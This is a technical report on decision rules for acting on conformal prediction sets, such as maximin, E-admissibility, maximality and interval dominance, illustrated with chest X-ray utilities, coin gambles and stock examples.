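# Decision rules for acting on set-valued predictions

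## What does a prediction set tell an agent, and what does it leave out?

A prediction set is a set of outcomes that a predictor reports as plausible for a case, with a stated probability that the set contains the true outcome. A system that reads chest X-rays might report "pneumonia or COVID-19" at a level of 95%. Another system might instead report a probability for each condition it covers. An agent could use those probabilities to calculate each action's expected value and choose the action with the highest, but it cannot do this with only a set, because the same set is compatible with many different probabilities.

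Statisticians have studied prediction sets since Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance regions in the early 1940s. Recent interest comes mostly from conformal prediction, a method that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators began to develop in 1998. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method is appealing because it attaches a guarantee to the output of any predictive model without assuming anything about the form of the data distribution. A poor model yields large sets, but the guarantee still holds. However, the guarantee is about how often the sets contain the truth, and an agent needs further argument to get from that to a good action.

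### How split conformal prediction builds a set

In this section, x is a case (an X-ray, say), y is an outcome, C(x) is the prediction set, and α is the miscoverage level, the permitted probability that the true outcome lies outside the set. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, has four steps.

1. Choose a score s(x,y) that is high when outcome y looks odd for case x. If a trained classifier gives y the probability p̂(y|x), a simple score is 1 − p̂(y|x).
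2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration data. Compute the score of each one with its true outcome.
3. Sort the n scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. This is the threshold q.
4. For a new case x, put into C(x) every outcome y whose score s(x,y) is at most q.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration X-rays and wants α = 0.05. Then k = 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.88, the set for a new X-ray contains every condition to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.12. If the classifier assigns 0.85 to pneumonia, 0.13 to COVID-19, and 0.01 each to a normal lung and lung opacity, the set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}. With fewer than 19 calibration X-rays, k would exceed n, so the method would set the threshold to infinity and every set would contain every condition.

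Any score function gives the guarantee, but the choice of score determines whether the sets are small enough to be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in applying the method.

### Why the truth lands in the set

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. The assumption fails when the population changes, as when a hospital calibrates on its winter patients and keeps the same threshold through the summer. The training data need not be exchangeable with these cases. Training the classifier on X-rays from another country will affect the size of the sets but not their coverage.

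Suppose we rank the new case's score, calculated with its still unknown true outcome, among the n calibration scores. Under exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks. The set contains the true outcome exactly when this score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score, which means it is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. This happens with probability k/(n+1), and k was chosen to make that at least 1−α. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof and credits the result to the 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. Ties between scores can only raise the probability. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), and in the hospital's case coverage is exactly 95/100.

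The argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier. It also treats both the calibration data and the new case as random, so the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, although the hospital draws only one and keeps it. For independent cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a formula for how far long-run coverage with a single calibration set strays from the target. The standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 0.7 with 999. This problem is minor and shrinks with more calibration data. The guarantee also averages over patients, which is a more serious problem.

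### What an average of 95% can hide

Marginal coverage means the set contains the truth with probability at least 1−α, averaged over all cases. Conditional coverage is the same guarantee for each x. Only marginal coverage follows from the argument about ranks.

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patients can stand for their X-ray, and the other 100, the frailest, need a portable machine at the bedside. The prediction sets contain the true condition for 882 of the 900 and for 68 of the 100.

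| Group | Patients | Truth in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Bedside | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The system meets its 95% target overall, but a doctor on the ward with the bedside machine faces an error rate of 32%. Marginal coverage allows even worse failures. If COVID-19 accounts for 5% of cases, sets that always omit COVID-19 but contain the truth in every other case have exactly 95% coverage. This matters more to an agent than to a statistician, because the outcome the sets keep missing may be the one where a wrong action does the most harm.

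When the groups are few and known in advance, computing a separate threshold for each one gives coverage within each group. The same approach gives coverage for each true outcome, by testing each candidate condition only against the calibration cases that had that condition. Each group or condition needs roughly 1/α calibration cases of its own (about 20 at α = 0.05), and a condition with fewer goes into every set.

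The remedy does not extend to individual patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a procedure has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, and the features x vary continuously, then at any x it must include each possible outcome with probability at least 1−α. A procedure that ignored the data, reporting every outcome with probability 1−α and an empty set otherwise, would do as well. This is because any particular x almost surely does not appear in the calibration data. The outcomes there could differ greatly from those nearby without affecting the sample, and a procedure whose guarantee covers every distribution has to allow for that. Conditional coverage therefore needs assumptions, such as that similar patients have similar outcomes, which the agent has to get from somewhere other than the conformal method.

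### The decision and the running example

This report uses the decision problem described by Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. The agent has a list of actions, a list of possible outcomes, and a utility u(a,y), which is the value of taking action a when the outcome is y. (Some authors prefer a loss ℓ(a,y), which measures how bad the same combination is.) The agent sees an input x, receives a prediction, and must pick an action before learning y.

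Their medical example uses chest X-rays from patients in four conditions, with four actions open to the doctor. The utilities are as follows.

| Action | If normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Kiyani and colleagues drew up these numbers with AI assistance to reflect clinical priorities, and their method would accept any others. The table is therefore best read as an illustration rather than a finding about medicine, though its structure is realistic enough. Each condition has one action worth 10. Doing nothing is right for a healthy patient and close to worthless for anyone else. Additional testing is the best action only for lung opacity, but it is worth at least 4 for every condition, and a cautious doctor might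 fall back on it.

If the doctor had probabilities, there would be a standard way to proceed. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same forecast, each outcome occurs as often as the forecast indicates. The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected utility for someone who takes the forecast as true. When forecasts are calibrated, no other way of turning them into actions does better on average. (Calibration is itself an average, over the cases that share a forecast.)

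For the patient with a 0.85 probability of pneumonia and a 0.13 probability of COVID-19, antibiotics have an expected utility of 8.95, additional testing 7.13 and quarantine 3.91, so antibiotics are the best response. The question is what the doctor should do when given only the set {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, without the probabilities.

### Two ways to read a set as a credal set

When an agent cannot settle on one probability distribution, decision theorists can represent its beliefs with a credal set, which is a set of distributions that are all compatible with what the agent knows. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) describes the members of this set as candidates for a true distribution that is only imprecisely known. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) traces the idea to Isaac Levi's work of 1980 and Peter Walley's of 1991. Credal sets can distinguish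 a coin known to be fair from a coin the agent knows nothing about. A single probability of 1/2 would describe both coins, but a credal set gives the unknown coin every probability of heads from 0 to 1.

Under a credal set, an action has a range of expected utilities instead of a single one, and rules such as maximin and E-admissibility are different ways of choosing between ranges. Applying any of these rules requires first turning the prediction set S into a credal set, and there are two natural ways to do this.

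On the certain reading, S definitely contains the truth, so the credal set consists of every distribution that puts all its probability on S. An action's lowest expected utility is its worst utility over the members of S, because one of these distributions puts all its probability on the worst member and no mixture can do worse. For S = {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, the expected utility of additional testing ranges from 7 to 8, that of antibiotics and that of quarantine each range from 3 to 10, and that of taking no action is always 0.

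The 1−α reading keeps the error rate. Here the credal set consists of every distribution that gives S a probability of at least 1−α, and the remaining α may fall anywhere. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) adopts this reading and works out the worst case. In terms of utility, the lowest expected value of action a is

(1−α) × (worst utility of a over S) + α × (worst utility of a over all outcomes).

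At α = 0.05, the floor for additional testing drops from 7 to 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 4 = 6.85, because the patient might be healthy. Its ceiling rises from 8 to 8.1. For no action, the range widens from exactly 0 to between 0 and 0.5. These changes are small because α is small and all the utilities lie between 0 and 10.

Neither reading follows from marginal coverage, which is a claim about patients on average. Under both readings, the truth lies in this particular patient's set, either for certain or with probability at least 95%. Kiyani and colleagues consider every joint distribution of cases and outcomes under which the sets contain the truth at least 1−α of the time overall. Some of these distributions allow the truth for a particular X-ray to always fall outside its set. One X-ray makes up far less than 5% of all cases, so the overall guarantee still holds if the sets do well enough elsewhere.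 Applying the 1−α reading to a single patient therefore assumes conditional coverage, at least approximately, and people make this assumption without noticing. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point to applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the familiar mistake of applying a confidence interval's 95% to the particular interval in front of the reader.

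### No ranking inside, no limit outside

Even if an agent accepts conditional coverage, a set omits two things that matter to the choice, the first of which is any ranking of its members. For a second patient, the classifier's probabilities are reversed, with COVID-19 at 0.85 and pneumonia at 0.13. The set is again {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, so a doctor who sees only the sets has to treat the two patients alike. But if the probabilities are calibrated, the best response changes to quarantine, at 8.95, and antibiotics drop to 3.91.

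Treating the members of the set as equally likely adds an assumption that the set does not support. Hullman and colleagues include this approach among the strategies a decision maker might use. It gives additional testing an expected utility of 7.5, against 6.5 for both antibiotics and quarantine, so both patients would be tested even though testing is not the best response for either of them.

The conformal method computes something like a ranking of outcomes and then discards it. An outcome's conformal p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the outcome's own, all divided by n+1. The prediction set lists the outcomes whose p-values exceed α but doesn't report the p-values, so members with p-values of 0.41 and 0.06 look the same. A p-value is not the probability that the outcome is the true one, so best response cannot use it directly, but it does carry information.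 *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) shows that the p-values define a credal set of their own, and that the conformal set is the smallest region to which every distribution in that credal set gives a probability of at least 1−α. This credal set is contained in the one from the 1−α reading, which uses only whether each p-value exceeds α.

A prediction set also leaves out how much harm could result when the truth lies outside it. The miscoverage level bounds only how often this happens, and *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* stresses that the loss may then be orders of magnitude larger than any loss within the set. Suppose the table had a fifth condition, outside the set, in which antibiotics would kill the patient, at a utility of −1,000. Antibiotics would still have a floor of 3 on the certain reading, but on the 1−α reading the floor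 would be 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −47. Whether an agent can safely use the certain reading therefore depends on the utilities of outcomes that the set does not list.

In the extreme case, a prediction set is empty. If the classifier is accurate enough on the calibration data for the threshold to be 0.4, a condition needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set. An X-ray for which the classifier gives two conditions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 then gets an empty set, which cannot contain the true condition. A worst case over no outcomes has no natural value, and *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) adopts the convention that it equals the highest attainable utility. The convention is mathematically convenient, but an agent that took this value literally would treat one of its most ambiguous X-rays as its safest case. Many practitioners avoid the problem by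 requiring every set to have at least one member.

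## Which actions do maximin, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance select?

A credal set gives each action a range of expected utilities, and the agent needs a rule for comparing the ranges. For example, when a doctor treats it as certain that {Pneumonia, COVID-19} contains the true diagnosis, additional testing has a higher minimum expected utility than antibiotics (7 against 3) but a lower maximum (8 against 10). Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules can select different actions.

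### Definitions

Γ-maximin chooses the action whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) cites Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 paper for this rule and compares it to a game against nature, in which nature picks the worst distribution for the agent. Γ-maximax, the optimistic counterpart, chooses the action whose highest expected utility is highest. Both rules usually pick a single action.

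Three other rules eliminate actions and may leave several.

- **E-admissibility** keeps an action if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Troffaes traces this rule to I. J. Good and Isaac Levi.
- **Maximality**, from Peter Walley's 1991 book, keeps an action unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set.
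- **Interval dominance** rejects an action if its highest expected utility is below another action's lowest. Marco Zaffalon and colleagues discuss it in a 2003 paper on diagnosing dementia.

An action is E-admissible if, under at least one distribution in the set, it does at least as well in expectation as every other action. Maximality is a weaker requirement because the distribution can differ for each action it is compared with. The two rules agree when there are only two actions, since each action is then compared with only one other.

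If the agent assumes that a prediction set S is certain to contain the truth, most of the rules become comparisons of entries in the utility table. An action's lowest expected utility is its worst utility over S, so Γ-maximin becomes maximin, which Abraham Wald proposed. Γ-maximax compares actions only by their best utility over S. Interval dominance rejects an action whose best utility over S is below another action's worst.

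On this reading, maximality rejects an action only if a single alternative is better for every outcome in S. Such an alternative is also better under any probability distribution over S. If an alternative fails to be better for even one outcome, it is not better under the distribution that makes that outcome certain, so it does not rule out the original action.

To find every E-admissible action, however, the agent also has to check probability distributions that are spread over several outcomes in S. An action that is best for some outcome in S is always E-admissible, but so is an action that is best only under one of these distributions.

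### The chest X-rays

These are the selections for four prediction sets under the utilities of Kiyani and colleagues, with each set taken as certain.

| Prediction set | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Pneumonia, COVID-19} | Testing | Antibiotics, quarantine, testing | Antibiotics, quarantine, testing | Antibiotics, quarantine, testing |
| {Normal, Pneumonia} | Testing | No action, antibiotics | No action, antibiotics, testing | No action, antibiotics, testing |
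| {Normal, Lung Opacity} | Testing | No action, testing | No action, testing | All four |
| All four conditions | Testing | All four | All four | All four |

For {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all select antibiotics, testing and quarantine. They reject taking no action because it is worth 0 for either condition, while every other action is worth at least 3. They keep the other three because each is best for some probability of COVID-19: antibiotics up to 3/8, testing from 3/8 to 2/3, and quarantine above 2/3. Maximin selects only testing, because its worst case is 7 and the worst case of both antibiotics and quarantine is 3.

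When the set contains all four conditions, the eliminating rules reject no action, because each action is best for one of the conditions. Maximin still picks testing, whose worst case is 4. When the set contains only one condition, every rule picks the best action for that condition. The differences between the rules therefore matter most for sets of intermediate size, as the two in the middle rows show.

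### A maximal action that is never best

With the set {Normal, Pneumonia}, maximin selects additional testing. Testing has a worst-case utility of 4, compared with 2 for both antibiotics and quarantine and 0 for no action. However, testing is not the best action under any probabilities for the two labels.

Let p be the probability of pneumonia. The expected utilities are:

- No action: 10 − 10p
- Antibiotics: 2 + 8p
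- Testing: 4 + 3p

Testing does better than antibiotics only if p is below 2/5, and better than no action only if p is above 6/13 (about 0.46). No value of p satisfies both conditions, so a doctor who assigns p a single value would prefer either no action or antibiotics to testing. Testing comes closest at p = 4/9, where its expected utility is 48/9 (about 5.33) and that of each alternative is 50/9 (about 5.56).

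Maximality selects testing because no single alternative is better both for a patient with pneumonia and for a healthy patient. Doing nothing is worse than testing if the patient has pneumonia, and antibiotics are worse than testing if the patient is healthy. Maximality rejects only quarantine, which is worse than testing in both cases.

This result assumes that the set certainly contains the true condition. On the 1−α reading from the previous section, the credal set also includes distributions that put up to α on conditions outside the set. At α = 0.05, one of these assigns 0.54 to a normal lung, 0.41 to pneumonia and 0.05 to lung opacity. Testing then has an expected utility of 5.53, no action 5.45 and antibiotics 5.38. Testing has a utility of 10 for lung opacity, and a 5% chance of that condition is enough to make testing the best action and therefore E-admissible. If α is below about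 0.03, no distribution in the credal set puts enough probability outside the set to make testing best.

Enlarging the credal set can add actions to the ones that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance keep, but it cannot remove any. Troffaes makes the same point in reverse, noting that these three rules leave fewer actions when the agent's beliefs are more determinate. Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax lack this property, because a change in the credal set may replace the action they pick with another.

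### Comparing values that cannot occur together

For the set {Normal, Lung Opacity}, the relevant utilities are:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lung Opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Testing is better than antibiotics and quarantine for both conditions, so maximality rejects those two and keeps testing and taking no action. Interval dominance keeps all four actions. The highest worst-case utility is 4, for testing, and the best utility of antibiotics is also 4, so it is not below that threshold. The same is true of quarantine.

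Interval dominance does not detect that testing is better than antibiotics because it compares the utility of antibiotics for a patient with lung opacity with the utility of testing for a patient with a normal lung. The patient has only one of these conditions, so the two utilities can't both apply. Maximality compares the two actions under the same condition each time.

The result also depends on how a definition treats ties. *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) rejects an action only if its ceiling is strictly below another action's floor, as here. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) counts a tie against the action with the lower range, which would eliminate antibiotics and quarantine. Troffaes applies interval dominance only after removing every action for which some alternative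 is at least as good for every outcome and better for at least one. With the outcomes limited to this set, that step would also eliminate both actions. Even without ties, interval dominance can keep more actions than maximality, as a coin example will show.

All of these comparisons assume that the outcome does not depend on the action. This is reasonable when the outcome is the condition the patient already has, but less so when it is whether the patient recovers, because the treatment affects recovery. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* extends maximin to such problems by giving each action its own prediction set. The agent then chooses the action whose worst utility over its own set is highest.

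If the agent has only a separate set of possible outcomes for each action, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all keep the same actions. This is because the agent cannot rule out that one action will have the best outcome in its set while every other action has the worst outcome in its own. In that scenario, the first action is best exactly when its highest utility is no lower than any other action's lowest. Maximality can eliminate more actions than interval dominance only if the agent knows how the outcomes of different actions are related.

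### Minimax regret and other ways to rank actions

An action's regret for a given outcome is the utility of the best available action minus its own utility. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret over the set is smallest. With {Normal, Pneumonia}, the largest regret is 10 for no action, 8 for antibiotics, 8 for quarantine and 6 for testing, so minimax regret selects testing, as maximin does.

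Minimax regret and maximin agree here because of the utility table, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent support for testing. The best action under each condition is worth exactly 10, so the regret of any action is 10 minus its utility. Minimizing the largest regret is therefore the same as maximizing the worst utility. The two rules can select different actions only if the best available utility differs between conditions.

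An investment example from Denœux has this feature. An investor chooses between stocks without any knowledge of which of three economic scenarios will occur. The payoffs are:

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 37 | 71 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 70 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 45 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | 76 | 27 |

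Maximin selects stock 1, maximax selects stock 3 and minimax regret selects stock 2. Stock 1 has a high maximum regret because it pays only 25 in scenario 2, where the best stock pays 96. This gap does not affect maximin, because 25 is not stock 1's worst payoff.

Denœux also includes the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of each action's worst and best payoffs. With equal weights, it selects stock 4. So does the Laplace criterion, which treats the three scenarios as equally likely. Each of the four stocks is the choice of at least one of the five rules.

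E-admissibility selects all four stocks. Stocks 2, 3 and 4 are each best in one scenario. Stock 1 isn't best in any scenario, but it has the highest expected payoff for an investor who rules out scenario 2 and considers the other two equally likely. That payoff is 30, and the next highest is 25.5, for stock 2.

Denœux's example originally has a fifth stock, which pays 35, 20 and 23. It never pays more than stock 1, and he discards it at the outset. Maximality would otherwise keep it, because it ties with stock 1 in scenario 3 and pays more than each of the other stocks in at least one scenario. Denœux and Troffaes both avoid this by removing such actions first.

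### What changes if the agent can randomise

So far the doctor has had to pick one of four actions. Suppose the doctor could also choose at random, taking no action with probability 4/9 and giving antibiotics with probability 5/9. With the set {Normal, Pneumonia}, the expected utility for a healthy patient is

4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 2 = 50/9,

and for a patient with pneumonia it is

4/9 × 0 + 5/9 × 10 = 50/9.

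If the doctor can randomise, maximin picks this mixture instead of testing, because the mixture has an expected utility of 50/9 (about 5.56) whichever condition is true, while testing has a worst case of 4. No other mixture has a higher worst-case expected utility, because at a pneumonia probability of 4/9 none of the four actions has an expected utility above 50/9, so no mixture of them does either.

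This mixture does not beat testing for both conditions, since testing is worth 7 for a patient with pneumonia. The doctor can beat testing for both with a different mixture, taking no action with probability 0.28 and giving antibiotics with probability 0.72. Its expected utility is 4.24 for a healthy patient and 7.2 for a patient with pneumonia, compared with 4 and 7 for testing. If mixtures are allowed, testing is therefore no longer maximal, because a single alternative is better for every condition in the set.

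Maximality and E-admissibility now agree about testing. Troffaes notes that the two rules coincide in general once the agent can choose any mixture of the available actions.

1. Suppose an action is E-admissible, so it is best under some distribution. The expected utility of a mixture under that distribution is an average of the expected utilities of the actions in it, none of which is higher than that of the best action. So no mixture can beat the action under every distribution.
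2. Suppose an action is not E-admissible, so at each distribution some alternative does better. The alternative may differ from one distribution to the next. But if the credal set is closed and convex (it contains its limits and all averages of its members), von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that one fixed mixture of the alternatives does better at every distribution. So the action is not maximal.

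The mixture with weights 0.28 and 0.72 is an example of what the second step guarantees. Taking no action beats testing when p is low, and antibiotics beat testing when p is high, so combining the two in these proportions beats testing across the whole range of p.

Randomising guarantees a utility of at least 50/9 in every condition, but only on average over the doctor's random choice. A patient with pneumonia may still receive no treatment, with a utility of 0, whereas testing always yields at least 4. Kiyani and colleagues consider only policies that do not randomise, and among these policies testing remains the maximin choice.

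### Troffaes's coin

In the X-ray examples, the agent knew nothing about the probabilities within a set. Troffaes compares the rules in a case where the agent knows a little more. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent chooses between six gambles. Each gamble's expected utility is linear in the probability of heads, so its lowest and highest values occur at the endpoints, 0.28 and 0.70.

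| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Rules that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Γ-maximax, E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | None |
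| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Γ-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Option 5 gives a utility of 2.35 for certain. Every other option has a lower minimum expected utility, so Γ-maximin selects option 5. Option 4's expected utility is below 2.35 under every permitted probability, so interval dominance rejects it.

Interval dominance and maximality disagree about option 6, and no tie is involved. Its ceiling of 2.78 is above 2.35, so interval dominance keeps it. But option 1 has a higher expected utility than option 6 whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, and the agent knows that it is at most 0.70, so maximality rejects option 6.

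Like testing for the set {Normal, Pneumonia}, option 5 is maximal but not E-admissible. Option 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 2/5, option 3 between 2/5 and 2/3, and option 1 above 2/3. Option 5 comes closest to being best at 2/5, but options 2 and 3 are still better there, each with an expected utility of 2.4. A mixture also beats option 5, since choosing option 2 with probability 1/5 and option 3 with probability 4/5 has an expected utility of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

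### Which rules imply which

Troffaes proves that the pattern in the coin example holds generally. Every Γ-maximax action is E-admissible, every E-admissible action is maximal, and interval dominance keeps every maximal action. Every Γ-maximin action is also maximal, but it need not be E-admissible, as option 5 shows. The proofs are short if the agent has already removed dominated actions and the credal set is closed.

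- **From Γ-maximax to E-admissible.** Take the distribution under which the Γ-maximax action reaches its highest expected utility. No other action can exceed that value under any distribution, so the Γ-maximax action is best under this one.
- **From E-admissible to maximal.** If an action is best under some distribution, no alternative beats it there, and so no alternative beats it under every distribution.
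- **From maximal to interval dominance.** If another action's floor were above this action's ceiling, the other action would beat it under every distribution, and it would not be maximal.
- **From Γ-maximin to maximal.** Suppose an alternative beats an action under every distribution. Then it does so under the distribution that is worst for the alternative, which means the alternative's floor is above the action's floor. The action therefore cannot have had the highest floor.

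None of these implications holds in reverse. Maximality may keep actions that E-admissibility would reject, and interval dominance may keep still more. Maximin, used alone, can select an action that does not maximise expected utility under any probability distribution. The definitions do not settle whether this is a fault in the action or a strength of the rule.

### How an agent can compute the selections

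If the agent is certain that the outcome lies in the prediction set, it can apply every rule except E-admissibility using only the utility table. Maximin finds each action's worst-case utility and selects the action with the highest. Interval dominance also uses each action's best-case utility. Maximality compares pairs of actions outcome by outcome.

For a general credal set, the basic tool is a linear program, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. To find an action's lowest expected utility, the agent minimises its expected utility over all probabilities that are non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy the bounds that define the credal set. How many programs the agent must solve depends on the decision rule.

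| Rule | Linear programs for k actions | For k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin or Γ-maximax | k | 4 |
| E-admissibility | k, each with extra constraints | 4 |
| Interval dominance | 2k − 1 | 7 |
| Maximality | k² − k | 12 |

Nakharutai and colleagues explain the count for interval dominance. The agent first computes all k floors and finds the highest. The action with that floor cannot have a ceiling below it, so the agent keeps it and computes ceilings only for the other k − 1 actions.

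Maximality needs more programs because the agent has to minimise the *difference* in expected utility for each ordered pair of actions. Comparing the two actions' separate minima would not work, since these may occur under different distributions.

To check E-admissibility, the agent solves one program for each action, searching the credal set for probabilities under which the action does at least as well as every alternative. If any exist, the action is E-admissible, as testing was under the probabilities 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05. This takes fewer programs than maximality, but each program has an additional constraint for each alternative. Troffaes reports that the best method he knows for also identifying every optimal mixture may require up to k! programs, which is 24 for four actions.

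The implications between the rules can save work. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) recommends applying interval dominance first when there are many options, because any action it rejects cannot be maximal. The agent can also find the best response to any one distribution in the credal set. That action is E-admissible and therefore maximal, so the agent does not need to test it further. However, Troffaes warns that interval dominance does not work with dynamic programming, the usual method of solving a problem with several steps backwards from the last one.

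For a single prediction set on the 1−α reading, the agent can avoid most of the linear programs. An action's floor is 1−α times its worst utility within the set plus α times its worst utility overall. The same formula, applied to the difference between two actions' utilities, gives the smallest difference in expected utility. The first action beats the second under every distribution exactly when this number is positive. For the set {Normal, Lung Opacity} at α = 0.05, testing exceeds antibiotics by at least 2 within the set and falls short by 3 for pneumonia, the worst case overall. The smallest difference in expected utility is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.75, so maximality still rejects antibiotics.

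Having many actions can still be a problem. If any combination of 20 labels can apply to a case, a classifier has more than a million possible predictions and about a trillion ordered pairs of them to compare. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) studies maximality and E-admissibility in problems of this kind, where an agent needs a method that uses the structure of the utilities instead of comparing every pair.

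## What speaks for and against each of these rules?

For the set {Normal, Pneumonia}, maximin recommends additional testing and E-admissibility rules it out. We can't determine from the X-ray which rule is right. Philosophers and economists usually evaluate such rules by listing properties that a sensible rule should have and looking for decision problems in which a rule lacks them.

### Does more information narrow the choice?

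An agent that learns more should be able to rule out more options. We can check this with the six gambles on Troffaes's coin. Suppose the agent at first knows nothing about the probability of heads, then learns the range from the previous section, then a narrower one.

| Probability of heads | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | All six | All six |
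| 0.28 to 0.70 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The other three rules keep fewer gambles as the range shrinks, but Γ-maximin selects a single gamble in every row, so someone who sees only its recommendation can't tell whether the agent had good evidence or none.

Troffaes accepts Γ-maximin for an agent that cares only about the most pessimistic solution. Its defenders can add that an agent has to act, and that information still helps, because the expected utility that Γ-maximin guarantees can never fall when the credal set shrinks. That guarantee is 2.35 in the first two rows and 2.45 in the third. The objection therefore matters more for a system that advises someone than for one that acts by itself.

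### Does the rule hold up over a sequence of choices?

Information that arrives partway through a problem can leave a decision-maker who uses Γ-maximin worse off. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued this in a 2004 paper comparing the rule with E-admissibility. The tree below reconstructs his argument by adding a fee to an example from Seamus Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*.

Someone will roll a fair die and toss a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1.

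- If the die lands even, the agent gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads.
- If the die lands odd, the agent gets one of two bets. Bet A pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Bet B pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails.

The agent can see the die before choosing a bet, at no cost, or pay £1 to fix its bet before the roll. Averaged over the die, the four strategies are worth:

| Strategy | Heads | Tails | Worst |
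|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then take A if odd | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, then take B if odd | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Pay £1 and fix A now | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay £1 and fix B now | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the agent waits and the die lands odd. Bet A then has a worst case of £0 and bet B has a worst case of £2, so Γ-maximin chooses B. An agent that foresees this values waiting at only £1. Fixing bet A has a worst case of £2 after the fee, so the agent pays to avoid free information. Yet waiting and then taking A would leave it exactly £1 better off, however the die and the coin land.

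The £6 causes the reversal. Before the roll, the chance of winning it on tails makes up for bet A's weakness on tails, but that chance is gone once the die lands odd.

A defender of Γ-maximin can reply that the agent should choose a complete strategy at the start and stick to it. The agent would then wait, take bet A, and secure an expected £3 without paying the fee. A designer could easily build this into an automated system. But the agent then has to take bet A when its own rule, applied afresh, favours bet B.

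E-admissibility and maximality avoid the problem. Before the roll and after an odd roll, bet A is better if the probability of heads is above 1/2, and bet B is better if it is below. Both rules keep the two free strategies and reject the two that cost £1.

#### Which rules allow backward induction

Sticking to a strategy also requires more computation if the agent has to list every strategy first. Backward induction avoids this by solving a decision tree from the last choice to the first and discarding options on the way. In *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) prove that backward induction gives the same answer as comparing complete strategies at the start if the rule is maximality or E-admissibility, but not if it is interval dominance or Γ-maximin.

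The main example is a walker who must decide whether to take a waterproof and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. Taking the waterproof is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather, while going without is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. There are six strategies, four of which begin with buying the newspaper. Under every distribution in the walker's credal set, taking the waterproof is better after a forecast of rain and leaving it is better after a dry forecast. Backward induction therefore removes three of the four newspaper strategies at once. The saving grows quickly with the number of choices, because a tree with n choices on every path has at least 2ⁿ strategies.

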